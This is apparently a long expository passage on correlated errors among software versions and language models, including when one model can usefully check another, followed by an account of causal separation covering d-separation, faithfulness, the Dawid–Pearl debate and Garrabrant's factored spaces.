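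The theorem concerns the average over all pairs a company might pick, so two particular programs may still fail on entirely different inputs and never fail together. The model fits what Knight and Leveson found. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Debugging can also make versions more alike, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of FaultTolerant Software* examines the trade-off between making each version more reliable and keeping the versions diverse.

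### Shared errors among language models

AI has made extra versions of a program cheap to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

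Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But a single bad program accounts for more than half of the failures in the 387 average, and two good programs can easily outvote a bad one.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested code from twelve models on 224 problems. Failures coincided significantly more often than chance would predict in 66% of pairs of programs, and in 72% for extreme inputs such as the largest allowed number. Voting among five programs raised the proportion of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independence would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

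Two models can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both models were wrong, more accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies.

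Models with nothing else in common can still share more errors than random picking would produce, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore estimated how tempting each wrong answer was from the behaviour of other models. It compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, scoring shared errors on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs with the most similar writing, judged by how well a compression program could exploit the overlap, scored 0.17. The least similar pairs scored 0.09, which is still above chance. Part of that remaining excess may arise because the baseline doesn't account for some questions being harder than others.

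Majority voting helps less when models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If the 15 models had erred independently and each had been right only 75% of the time, their vote would have been right on about 98% of the questions.

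### How many opinions is that?

Positively correlated errors make an average of opinions less precise. If n opinions have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their average is as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied this formula to language models that judge which of two responses is better. It compared three of the strongest commercial models with ten judges, made by giving two different prompts to each of five small, freely downloadable models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) concerns rough numerical estimates, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) forecasts on 568 questions.

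| Models | Opinions | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models as judges | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Different small models making estimates | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

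Using models from different companies in the judging task did little to make their errors independent. The strong judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for the difficulty of each comparison, which they measured by the small models' mistakes, and the correlation barely changed. This suggests that the strong models share something beyond a tendency to fail on hard cases, although the adjustment would miss cases that are hard only for strong models.

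The average correlation between pairs of language models doesn't determine how often they all fail at once, for the same reason that pairs of coins don't reveal the parity. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and compares the actual and predicted rates for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations. No method that picks one of the models' answers can succeed on those problems. With only 17 such problems, a few mistakes in the answer key would noticeably change the rate.

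### Using one model to check another

If two judges each choose correctly between two responses 92% of the time and their errors are independent, fewer than 1 in 100 of their agreements will be wrong. If their errors have the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, about 5 in 100 will be wrong. Agreement is still useful in that case, but it reduces the chance of error only from 8% to 5%. Hossain and colleagues also found that, in up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, counting every vote as independent evidence made one system look significantly better than another when a test that allowed for the shared errors did not.

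A checker that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks will approve those mistakes. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for other models. The key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that produced it, particularly those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

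Choosing a less similar checker can mean choosing a less accurate one. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of strong and small judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six strong ones doubled the equivalent number of independent opinions, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But the three strongest judges alone reached 93.3%.

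Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tried to measure the benefit of a different reviewer directly, using 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 with 150 errors planted in them. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also notes that the records of the same-model reviews lack the original output, which makes the comparison less certain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better as a reviewer than Opus 4.6.

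## When is one variable causally separated from another?

"Causally separated" can mean that changing one variable makes no difference to the other. It can also mean that neither variable influences the other and they have no common cause. Cheryl's banana eating has no effect on her migraines, but her potassium deficiency causes both, so the two are separated only in the first, weaker sense.

### Levels of "no effect"

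The usual definition is that X has no effect on Y if the distribution of Y, P(Y | do(X = x)), is the same for every x. People also use "no effect" for a stronger claim, that changing X would leave Y the same in every individual case, and for a weaker one, that it would leave the average of Y the same.

| Claim | What stays the same when X changes | True of coin A's effect on parity C, with fair coins? |
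|---|---|---|
| No effect in any individual case | the value of Y, every time | no |
| No effect in distribution | the probability of each value of Y | yes |
| No effect on average | the average of Y | yes |

If no individual case changes, the distribution can't change, and if the distribution stays the same, so does the average. Neither implication holds in reverse. Suppose everyone's blood pressure is 120 without a drug, and the drug lowers it to 100 in half of patients and raises it to 140 in the rest. The average is still 120, but the distribution has changed.

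The answers for the coins differ between the first two rows only because coin B is fair. If B lands heads nine times in ten, P(C = 1 | do(A = a)) is 0.9 with A set to tails and 0.1 with A set to heads. A affects each individual toss as before, but now it also changes how often C = 1. A drug trial could miss an effect for the same reason. If half of patients recover only with the drug and the other half only without it, half of each group will recover, and the trial will find no effect even though the drug determines whether each patient recovers.

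We can't test a claim about an individual case directly, because nobody can make the same toss twice, once with A heads and once with A tails. To say that C would have been different, we have to assume that B would have landed the same way. If B were tossed again, C would change only half the time. *Counterfactual spaces* (Park, Yang and Icard, 2026) makes this assumption an explicit part of the model. It treats the actual and imagined situations as two "worlds" and uses a joint probability distribution to specify how much they have in common. In one of its examples, 90% of patients survive a disease, and a patient who survives in one world has a 99% chance of surviving in the other, because the patient's underlying health is the same in both but some of the luck differs. In structural causal models, a more common framework in which each variable is a function of its causes and some random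 noise, the noise is identical in both worlds by definition.

### Effects that appear only in combination

Park and colleagues work with "causal spaces", a framework from 2023 that takes as its starting point the distribution that would result from setting any group of variables to any values. In this framework, X can have three kinds of relationship to Y:

- X has an active effect if some way of setting X alone changes the distribution of Y.
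- X has no effect if P(Y | do(X = x, S = s)) = P(Y | do(S = s)) for every x and for every group S of other variables that someone might set as well, including none.
- X has a dormant effect in the remaining cases, where setting X alone changes nothing but setting it together with something else does.

Their example has three bits, and the third is 0 with probability 1/2. Setting the first bit to 0 doesn't change that probability. Setting the second to 0 lowers it to 1/4, and setting both to 0 lowers it to 1/8. The first bit therefore has a dormant effect on the third. Coin A also has a dormant effect on the parity, C. If someone places B heads up, C is still 1 half the time, but if they place A heads up as well, C is always 0.

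If we leave B out of the model, A has nothing left to combine with, and the dormant effect becomes "no effect". Park and colleagues point out that "no effect" and "dormant effect" both depend on which other variables the model includes, whereas an active effect stays active regardless. Someone who claims that X has no effect on Y in this strict sense therefore needs to specify which other variables they considered changing.

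*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (Park and Zhou, 2025) defines effects for particular settings and events rather than whole variables. In its example, a traveller has a 0.625% chance of having to pay 1,000 Swiss francs for an accident. The chance becomes 0% if someone makes the traveller buy insurance and 1.5% if someone prevents it, so both settings have an active effect on that event. The definitions are meant for data such as images and text, where a single pixel or word means little. For example, a language model's prompt trivially affects whether its output is about sports, and the useful question is which prompts do so.

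Park and Zhou also prove that if no setting of X has an active effect on an event, then the event is independent of X whenever an experimenter draws X at random, from any distribution. Having no effect in distribution therefore amounts to statistical independence in an experiment, though X and the event can still be strongly correlated in records of the undisturbed system.

Park and Zhou's definition compares the result of each intervention with the undisturbed system, whereas the usual one compares the results of different interventions with each other. Suppose that a lamp lights only when a switch and a fair coin disagree, and that someone always sets the switch to match the coin, so the lamp never lights. If an experimenter sets the switch without looking at the coin, the lamp lights half the time in either position. The position of the switch therefore has no effect in distribution under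 the usual definition, but both positions have an active effect under Park and Zhou's, because each raises the probability of light from 0 to 1/2.

### Finding the open paths

For the stronger kind of separation, where nothing connects the variables, researchers use a rule that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, called d-separation. Given a causal graph, two variables X and Y, and a set Z of variables whose values are already known, it works as follows:

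1. List every path between X and Y. A path can follow arrows forwards or backwards but can't visit any variable twice.
2. Classify each variable in the middle of a path. It is a chain if the arrows run through it (→ M →), a fork if they both leave it (← M →), and a collider if they both enter it (→ M ←).
3. Mark where each path is blocked. A chain or fork blocks the path if it is in Z. A collider blocks the path unless it is in Z.
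4. For each collider that isn't in Z, check its descendants, which are the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forwards. If any of them is in Z, the collider doesn't block the path.

One blockage is enough to close a path. If every path is blocked, Z d-separates X from Y.

The rule for colliders reverses the rule for the others because learning about a common effect makes its causes dependent. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 1988) gives the example of rain and a broken pipe, either of which can make a pavement wet. The two are independent until someone learns that the pavement is wet, and then evidence of rain makes a broken pipe less likely. Learning about a descendant of the collider has a similar effect because the descendant is evidence about the collider. Suppose a scorekeeper records the parity of two fair coins correctly nine times in ten. If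 the record is 1 and the second coin landed heads, the first landed tails with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 without the record.

Geiger and Pearl also work through a graph with five numbered variables. With everyday names, its arrows are:

- season → sprinkler and season → rain
- sprinkler → wet pavement and rain → wet pavement
- wet pavement → someone slips

There are two paths between the sprinkler and the rain. The season is a fork on one, and the pavement is a collider on the other.

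| Already known | Path through season | Path through pavement | Sprinkler and rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | open | blocked | connected |
| season | blocked | blocked | d-separated |
| season and state of pavement | blocked | open | connected |
| season and whether someone slipped | blocked | open | connected |

In a given season, knowing whether the sprinkler ran doesn't help us tell whether it rained. But if the pavement is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained. If we know only that someone slipped, and not that the pavement was wet, the sprinkler being off is still evidence of rain, but weaker evidence.

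Rain and slipping are also connected by two paths, one through the pavement alone and the other through the season, the sprinkler and then the pavement. The pavement is the middle variable of a chain on both paths, so knowing its state d-separates rain from slipping, even though rain causes people to slip. The sprinkler and the rain are connected when nothing is known, although neither affects the other. If two variables are d-separated when nothing is known, neither can affect the other, because a series of arrows from one to the other would be an open path. This conclusion does not follow when Z contains any variables.

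Large graphs can have a huge number of paths. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 1989) presents an algorithm that avoids listing them all by searching outwards from X and taking only the steps the rule allows. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows.

### What the rule guarantees

The rule mentions only arrows, so connecting it to probabilities requires an assumption about how the two are related. A distribution fits a graph if the probability of any full combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. For the five variables, this is

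P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(pavement | sprinkler, rain) × P(slip | pavement).

This is equivalent to the causal Markov condition, which *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) defines as each variable being independent of its non-descendants given its direct causes.

The central theorem has two halves:

- **Soundness.** If Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph.
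- **Completeness.** If Z doesn't d-separate them, then X and Y are dependent given Z in at least one distribution that fits the graph.

The sprinkler and the rain show why soundness holds in a simple case. Summing the product over all states of the pavement and of slipping removes the last two factors, since each sums to 1. Dividing what remains by P(season) gives P(sprinkler, rain | season) = P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season), which is the definition of independence given the season.

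Thomas Verma proved soundness in 1986, and *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 1988) presents the result. Geiger and Pearl proved completeness by constructing, for any pair the rule leaves connected, a distribution in which the pair is dependent. They also showed that a single distribution can contain all of a graph's dependences. That proof used normal distributions, and *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks* (Meek, 1995) extends the result to variables with a finite number of values.

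Soundness means that separated variables are independent in every distribution that fits the graph. Completeness means only that variables joined by an open path are dependent in at least one such distribution. Two variables can therefore be independent in the data at hand despite an open path between them, such as the arrow from coin A to the parity.

### When effects cancel

Researchers who infer a causal graph from data usually assume faithfulness, which means that the distribution has no independences except those that d-separation implies.

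Suppose that a hospital gives higher doses of a drug to sicker patients. Let U be the severity of a patient's illness, X the dose and Y how well the patient recovers, all measured relative to the average. U, e₁ and e₂ are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The other two variables are

X = U + e₁ and Y = X − 2U + e₂.

Each extra unit of the drug (X) improves recovery (Y) by 1, and each unit of severity (U) worsens it by 2. The covariance of X and Y is the variance of X minus twice the covariance of X and U, which is 2 − 2 = 0. For jointly normal variables like these, zero covariance implies independence. The hospital's records will therefore show no relationship between dose and recovery, even though raising any patient's dose by 1 would raise recovery by 1. Patients on a dose of x have an average severity of x/2, which lowers their recovery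 by x and offsets the benefit of the drug. If the hospital compared only patients of equal severity, it would find a correlation of 0.71 between dose and recovery.

Now suppose the drug does nothing and severity raises both variables, so that X = U + e₁ and Y = U + e₂. (Y could be the length of the hospital stay.) The covariance is 1 and both variances are 2, so the correlation is 0.5. But setting either variable has no effect on the other for any patient. Using correlation to judge whether X and Y are causally separated would therefore give the wrong answer for both hospitals.

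Meek gives the standard defence of faithfulness, that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. If severity worsened recovery by b per unit, the covariance would be 2 − b, which is zero only when b is exactly 2. Meek proved that, for any graph over variables with finitely many values, the unfaithful choices of probabilities have total volume zero, so probabilities drawn from any smooth distribution would have zero chance of being unfaithful. An equivalent result was already known for normal distributions.

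Meek also noted that near violations are the harder problem in practice. If b is 1.9, the correlation between dose and recovery is about 0.04, and a thousand patient records would usually not be enough to distinguish it from zero, even though the drug works just as well as before. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) examines how common such cases are among linear models with coefficients between −1 and 1. Three variables already have six correlations that could vanish, and each is zero on a surface in the space of coefficients. The surfaces have no volume, but they curve, and together they come close to much of the space. With ten variables, each directly linked to two others on average, a large share of models had a connected pair with a correlation below 0.01. The problem is smaller if researchers know the order in which the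 variables arise and can measure all of them, because they can then test each arrow separately.

The argument from coincidence has another weakness. A missing arrow means that a coefficient is exactly 0, and a smooth distribution over coefficients gives that probability zero too. In *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) note that a missing arrow can still be plausible in advance, because a mechanism may simply not involve a given variable, whereas a cancellation needs separate mechanisms to match. But they argue that data can't rule out near cancellations, so methods shouldn't rely on exact independence. They propose assuming instead that a weak association limits how strong the effect can be, and estimating that limit from past experiments on similar problems.

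Cancellation is also much more likely when something has been designed or has evolved to produce it. People make coins fair on purpose. In one-time pad encryption, the sender combines each bit of a message with a random bit, as the parity combines two coins, to make the result independent of the message. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) describes a gene A that affects gene C both directly and through gene B, where B compensates and keeps C stable. The paper argues that evolved and engineered systems often contain such arrangements, so cancellations are very likely in practice.

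Interventions don't always reveal a cancellation. In the hospital, setting the dose at random would show that the drug works, but suppressing gene A leaves C unchanged because the compensation still operates. If the compensation is exact, C doesn't change even in individual cases, and A's direct effect on C appears only if someone also holds B fixed. Mazaheri and colleagues therefore assume only that changing a variable changes each variable that it affects directly and by no other route. Under this assumption, suppressing A must change B but need not change C, which A affects both directly and through B.

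Variables that are exact functions of others pose another problem. Garrabrant and colleagues show that in general no graph matches all of these variables' independences.

### Where the causal meaning comes from

The theorem about d-separation would hold even if the arrows had nothing to do with causes. In *Beware of the DAG!*, Dawid (2010) criticizes attempts to draw causal conclusions from directed acyclic graphs (DAGs, graphs whose arrows never form a loop) fitted to purely observational data. Dawid argues that this practice needs more explicit justification than it usually gets, and that researchers should keep the formal language of causation separate from their intuitive assumptions about causes.

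The graphs T → Y and T ← Y both imply no independences, so observational data can't distinguish between them. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2022) addresses this by adding a variable F that records whether T arises naturally or someone sets it, and if so to what value. The graph F → T → Y implies that, given T, the distribution of Y doesn't depend on how T came about, as we would expect if T causes Y without confounding. In the graph F → T ← Y, T is a collider, so F and Y are d-separated, which means that setting T doesn't change the distribution of Y.

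With this addition, we can also use d-separation to check for effects. In the second hospital, where severity raises both X and Y, the only path from the intervention to Y is F → X ← U → Y. The collider at X blocks this path, so X has no effect on Y even though they are correlated.

Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, objects that the extra variable F is redundant. A researcher must already understand the arrows causally to know where to attach F, and that understanding must come from expert judgment because data alone can't supply it. Pearl used a similar intervention variable in the early 1990s and soon dropped it. In Pearl's view, people store causal knowledge as a picture of which variables "listen to" which others. They can easily check a graph against what they know, such as that roosters don't cause the sunrise, but struggle to check a list of conditional independences.

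Dawid answers that he and Pearl largely agree. Neither would start from a graph that merely fits the observational data, and Pearl's graphs implicitly contain an intervention variable for everything in them. Dawid prefers to draw these variables because assumptions that stay implicit may go unexamined. Drawing them also lets a researcher leave out interventions that make no sense. Soares and colleagues build on Dawid's approach and point out that many variables in real data have no well-defined intervention. Pearl, however, wants to be able to say that the moon causes the tides without imagining that anyone moves the moon. Dawid would like a better account of such cases but finds the metaphor of "listening" obscure. He suggests looking for relationships that stay the same across different settings. For example, a medical test may have the same error rates for everyone who takes it.

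Their deeper disagreement is about individual cases. Dawid's approach compares distributions, so it can express the claim that a drug has no effect on recovery rates, but not the claim that a particular patient would have recovered without it. Pearl considers this a serious loss because questions about personalized treatment, or about what caused a particular outcome, depend on such claims. Dawid replies that structural causal models can answer these questions only by assuming that the noise, and nothing else, would have been the same in the imagined situation. He knows of no one who has tried to justify this assumption. In the example of the two coins, it means assuming that B would have landed the same way.

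## When does independence come from the structure of a process rather than its exact probabilities?

Two coins tossed separately are independent however biased they are. The first coin and the parity (whether the total number of heads is even or odd) are independent only if the second coin is fair. A causal graph can distinguish these cases because it has no open path between the coins but has an arrow from the first coin to the parity. Graphs work less well when some variables are exact functions of others, and Garrabrant and colleagues developed factored spaces to draw the same distinction in such cases.

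### A mean that no graph can represent

Their example has a list of measurements, the mean of those measurements, and a third variable that equals the mean plus random noise. The third variable could be the number on a faulty display. Three statements are then true:

- For someone who knows the mean, the measurements give no further information about the display.
- For someone who knows the measurements, the mean gives no further information about the display, because anyone can calculate the mean from the measurements.
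- For someone who knows nothing yet, the measurements and the mean both give information about the display.

No causal graph over these variables has exactly these independences. Two variables with an arrow between them are never d-separated, whatever we condition on. So there can't be an arrow between the measurements and the display, which are independent given the mean, or between the mean and the display, which are independent given the measurements. The display would then have no arrows, and the graph would wrongly imply that it is independent of the measurements and the mean. The natural graph, measurements → mean → display, is sound but doesn't imply that the mean and the display are independent given the measurements.

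Exact relations like this are common. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the temperature of a gas, which is a function of its particles' energies, and the position of an object in an image, which is a function of the pixels. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) adds near-exact relations, such as those between neighbouring points on a climate map. It notes that a graph whose points stand for groups of variables can still be faithful when the relations inside a group are not. But this doesn't help someone who wants to reason about the measurements and their mean together.

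### Factors and histories

A factored space is a set of states written as a product of factors. Each state consists of one value from every factor, and every such combination is a state, so the factors are variation independent. A distribution factorizes over the space if the factors are also statistically independent, so that the probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of its factor values. All other variables are functions of the factors, much as all variables in a structural causal model are functions of independent noise. For the two coins, the natural factors are the first and second tosses.

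The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. The history of A is the first toss, and the history of B is the second. The history of the parity, C, contains both tosses, because neither toss alone determines whether the coins match. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors, so A and B are structurally independent but A and C are not.

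The definition makes sense only if there is a single smallest set. Suppose that two sets of factors, J and K, each determine a variable, and that two states, s and t, agree on every factor that J and K share. Since every combination of factor values is a state, some state u matches s on J and t everywhere else. Then u also matches t on all of K, so the variable has the same value in all three states. The factors that J and K share are therefore enough to determine the variable. In a finite space, repeating this argument leads to a unique smallest set.

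### Histories after learning something

The argument can fail when someone learns a fact, because that removes states. If they learn that the coins match, only two states remain, both tails and both heads. Either toss alone now determines A, but the set containing only the first toss and the set containing only the second have no factors in common. Keeping the old histories would not solve the problem, because A and B would still count as independent even though each now determines the other.

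Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also require that, among the remaining states, the factors in a history be variation independent of the factors outside it. When the coins match, the first toss alone does not meet this requirement. Each coin can still land either way, so variation independence would require all four combinations to be possible, but only two remain. Only the empty set and the set of both tosses meet the requirement. Because A still varies, its history can't be empty, so it must contain both tosses.

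| Variable | History with nothing known | History if the first coin landed heads | History if the coins match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first coin) | first toss | none | both tosses |
| B (second coin) | second toss | second toss | both tosses |
| C (parity) | both tosses | second toss | none |

A variable that can no longer vary has an empty history. X and Y are structurally independent given Z if their histories are disjoint for every value that Z can take. A and B are therefore structurally independent when nothing is known, but not once the parity is known.

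The same rules reproduce all three statements about the faulty display, including the one that the graph missed. Let the list of measurements be one factor of the space and the noise another. If the measurements are known, the mean has an empty history and the display's history contains only the noise. If only the mean is known, the display's history still contains only the noise, and the history of the measurements doesn't include the noise. If nothing is known, the measurements, the mean and the display all have the measurement factor in their histories.

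### The theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that X and Y are structurally independent given Z exactly when they are statistically independent given Z in every distribution that factorizes over the space. Garrabrant (2021) proved an earlier version in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, using the term "orthogonality" for structural independence.

One direction is fairly easy. Suppose the histories of X and Y are disjoint given Z = z, and let J be the history of X. The states with Z = z then form a product of two parts, one for the factors in J and one for the rest. X depends only on the J part and Y only on the other. Let p and q be the probabilities of the two parts. Let p′ be the share of p in which X = x, and q′ the share of q in which Y = y. Then

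P(x, z) = p′q, P(y, z) = pq′, P(x, y, z) = p′q′ and P(z) = pq.

It follows that P(x, z) × P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) × P(z), which is the definition of conditional independence, multiplied out.

The other direction starts from independence in every factorizing distribution and has to show that no factor is in both histories. The proof goes as follows:

1. Call a factor relevant to X if changing that factor's probabilities, and nothing else, can change the probability of some value of X given Z = z.
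2. Take two distributions, P and Q, that differ in only one factor. Their average also factorizes, so X and Y are independent given Z in all three. Multiplying out the three equations gives [P(x | z) − Q(x | z)] × [P(y | z) − Q(y | z)] = 0. The change from P to Q can therefore affect X or Y, but not both.
3. If a factor affects X for one such pair of distributions, it also affects X for all pairs close enough to that one, so it has no effect on Y for any of them. The effect on Y, once multiplied out, is a polynomial in the probabilities, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. A factor that is relevant to X is therefore never relevant to Y.
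4. The relevant factors turn out to be exactly the factors in the history. This is the most laborious part of the proof.

The coins show how the second step detects a shared factor. Suppose the second coin lands heads nine times in ten. Raising the first coin's probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.6 then raises the probability that A = 1 by 0.2 and lowers the probability that C = 1 from 0.58 to 0.42. This single change affects both variables, so A and C can't be independent in every factorizing distribution.

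In a stronger version of the theorem, X and Y are structurally independent given Z if they are independent given Z in some factorizing distribution and in all factorizing distributions sufficiently close to it. This again holds because a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere. So if an independence is not structural, arbitrarily small changes to the factors' probabilities can break it.

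### A fragile independence

Let p be the probability that the first coin lands heads and q the probability that the second does. The gap between the actual probability that A and C are both 1 and the probability that independence would predict is

P(A = 1, C = 1) − P(A = 1) × P(C = 1) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q).

This is zero when q is 1/2, whatever p is. It is also zero if the first coin always lands the same way, since A then never varies. If the first coin is fair and the second lands heads 51% of the time, the probability that A = 1 is 0.49 when the coins differ and 0.51 when they match, so A and C are no longer independent.

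Garrabrant and colleagues use the same example but bias the wrong coin. They write that the first coin and the parity stop being independent if the first coin lands one way 51% of the time. In fact, independence requires only that the second coin be fair, so the first can have any bias. The mistake doesn't affect their theorem.

The coin example does show that an independence can depend on some probabilities and not on others. In one-time pad encryption, the encrypted text is independent of the message however predictable the message is, as long as the random key bits, which play the part of the second coin, are fair and independent of the message. The message and the encrypted text are still structurally dependent, because the encrypted text is computed partly from the message. Someone who can guarantee a fair key can still rely on the independence, but it will fail if the key is biased.

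### Turning a graph into a factored space

Any causal graph over variables with finitely many values can be turned into a factored space. Each variable gets one factor for every combination of values that its direct causes can take, and that factor specifies what the variable will be in that case. If a drug affects recovery, the factors are:

- whether the patient takes the drug
- whether the patient recovers if they take it
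- whether the patient recovers if they don't

The first factor determines which of the other two gives the actual outcome, so the history of recovery contains all three. The construction treats the two possible outcomes as independent of each other. This doesn't change the possible distributions of drug and recovery, but it isn't evidence that a patient's outcomes with and without the drug are unrelated.

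In the earlier wet-pavement graph, the sprinkler and the rain each get one factor per season. Without conditioning, both histories contain the season. Given that it is summer, each variable's history contains only its own summer factor, so the histories are disjoint, which agrees with d-separation.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that sets of variables in the graph are d-separated exactly when they are structurally independent in the corresponding factored space. Structural independence also applies to any function of the variables, such as a sum or a mean, without adding a point to the graph for it. Some factored spaces, including the one for the faulty display, have no matching graph.

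### Structural time

Histories also define an order on variables. X is structurally before Y if every factor in the history of X is also in the history of Y, and strictly before Y if the history of Y also contains other factors. With the two tosses as factors, each coin is strictly before the parity, but neither coin is before the other, even if the tosses take place a year apart. For variables in a causal graph, X is strictly before Y exactly when a series of arrows leads from X to Y.

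According to Garrabrant and colleagues, if X is structurally before Y and the factors become known one at a time, the value of X is always settled before that of Y or at the same moment. This holds for the variables as a whole, but not in every individual case. Let D be 1 if both coins land heads and 0 otherwise. The second coin, B, is structurally before D, yet if the first coin lands tails, D is already settled as 0 while the second coin is still in the air. The definition guarantees only that by the time all of D's factors are known, all of B's are too.

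An equivalent definition, which doesn't use histories, is that X is before Y exactly when every variable structurally independent of Y is also structurally independent of X. Garrabrant considers this a natural philosophical account of time that could hold outside the theory of factored sets. The definition also suggests that patterns of independence in data could reveal the order in which variables arise.

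### Four outcomes, four factorizations

All these verdicts depend on the choice of factors. Garrabrant shows that a set of four outcomes has exactly four factorizations. For the coins, they are:

| Factors | Structurally independent pair | Structural time |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | A and B come before C |
| A and C | A and C | A and C come before B |
| B and C | B and C | B and C come before A |
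| the whole outcome, as one factor | none | all three are simultaneous |

If both coins are fair, the distribution factorizes in all four ways, so no amount of data on the outcomes can distinguish between them. If only the second coin is biased, A and C can no longer be the factors, but B and the parity C still can, because they are independent whenever the first coin is fair. If both coins are biased, A and B are the only pair that can be the factors. The single factor is always possible, but it implies no independence between variables that vary.

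Knowing the process can show which variables are the factors when the probabilities alone don't. If the two coins are tossed separately, the factors are the first coin (A) and the second coin (B). If an experimenter instead sets the parity (C) with a spare coin and places the second coin to match, the factors are A and C. The first coin and the parity then stay independent even if the first coin or the spare coin is biased.

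The number of factorizations grows quickly with the size of the set. Garrabrant counts 1,681 for eight outcomes and more than 181 billion for sixteen. But a set with a prime number of outcomes has only one factorization, which has a single factor.

Garrabrant connects the choice of factors to a puzzle about concepts that goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1, and is coloured blue or green by a separate random choice. We could call it "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Number and "bleen or grue" together identify the symbol just as well as number and colour do. But if number and colour are the factors, the history of "bleen or grue" contains both of them, so it is less basic than colour in a precise sense. If the process had instead chosen the number and "bleen or grue" separately, colour would be the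 less basic concept.

### Inferring the order from data

Garrabrant originally aimed to infer structural time from data. Most methods of causal discovery start with a list of variables, and choosing that list involves assumptions. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason about the wrong variables. Garrabrant instead starts with a set of possible outcomes and considers every variable that could be defined on them. The underlying factored set may also contain factors that the outcomes don't fully determine.

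Suppose that A and C are structurally independent and that neither is constant. Since B and C together determine A, every factor in the history of A is in the history of B or of C. None of them is in the history of C, so they are all in the history of B. By the same argument, the history of B contains the history of C, which includes at least one factor that is not in the history of A. A is therefore strictly before B, whatever hidden factors there may be.

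This result is striking because d-separation can't distinguish A → B from A ← B. Suppose A is 1 with probability 0.7, and B is a copy of A made by a device that gets 40% of copies wrong, whatever the value of A. C records whether the copy is wrong and is independent of A, so we correctly infer that A comes before B. A process that set B first could produce the same data, but only if A matched B about 78% of the time when B is 1 and about 39% of the time when B is 0. C would be independent of A only if these probabilities had exactly the right values. The inference relies on rejecting this as too great a coincidence, much as the faithfulness assumption rules out exact cancellation.

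When both coins are fair, all three pairs among A, B and C are independent. Applying the argument to A and C puts C strictly before B, but applying it to A and B puts B strictly before C. No factored set makes all three pairs structurally independent, so at least one of the independences is a coincidence of the exact probabilities. Garrabrant acknowledges that the framework has no reasonable way to handle four equally likely outcomes.

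Mayer (2024), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, gives a similar argument for real-valued variables. If V is independent of V + W, and this independence doesn't depend on the exact probabilities, then V is a direct or indirect cause of W. Mayer describes this as a toy example. It shows that such inferences are possible in principle, but not that they work on real data.

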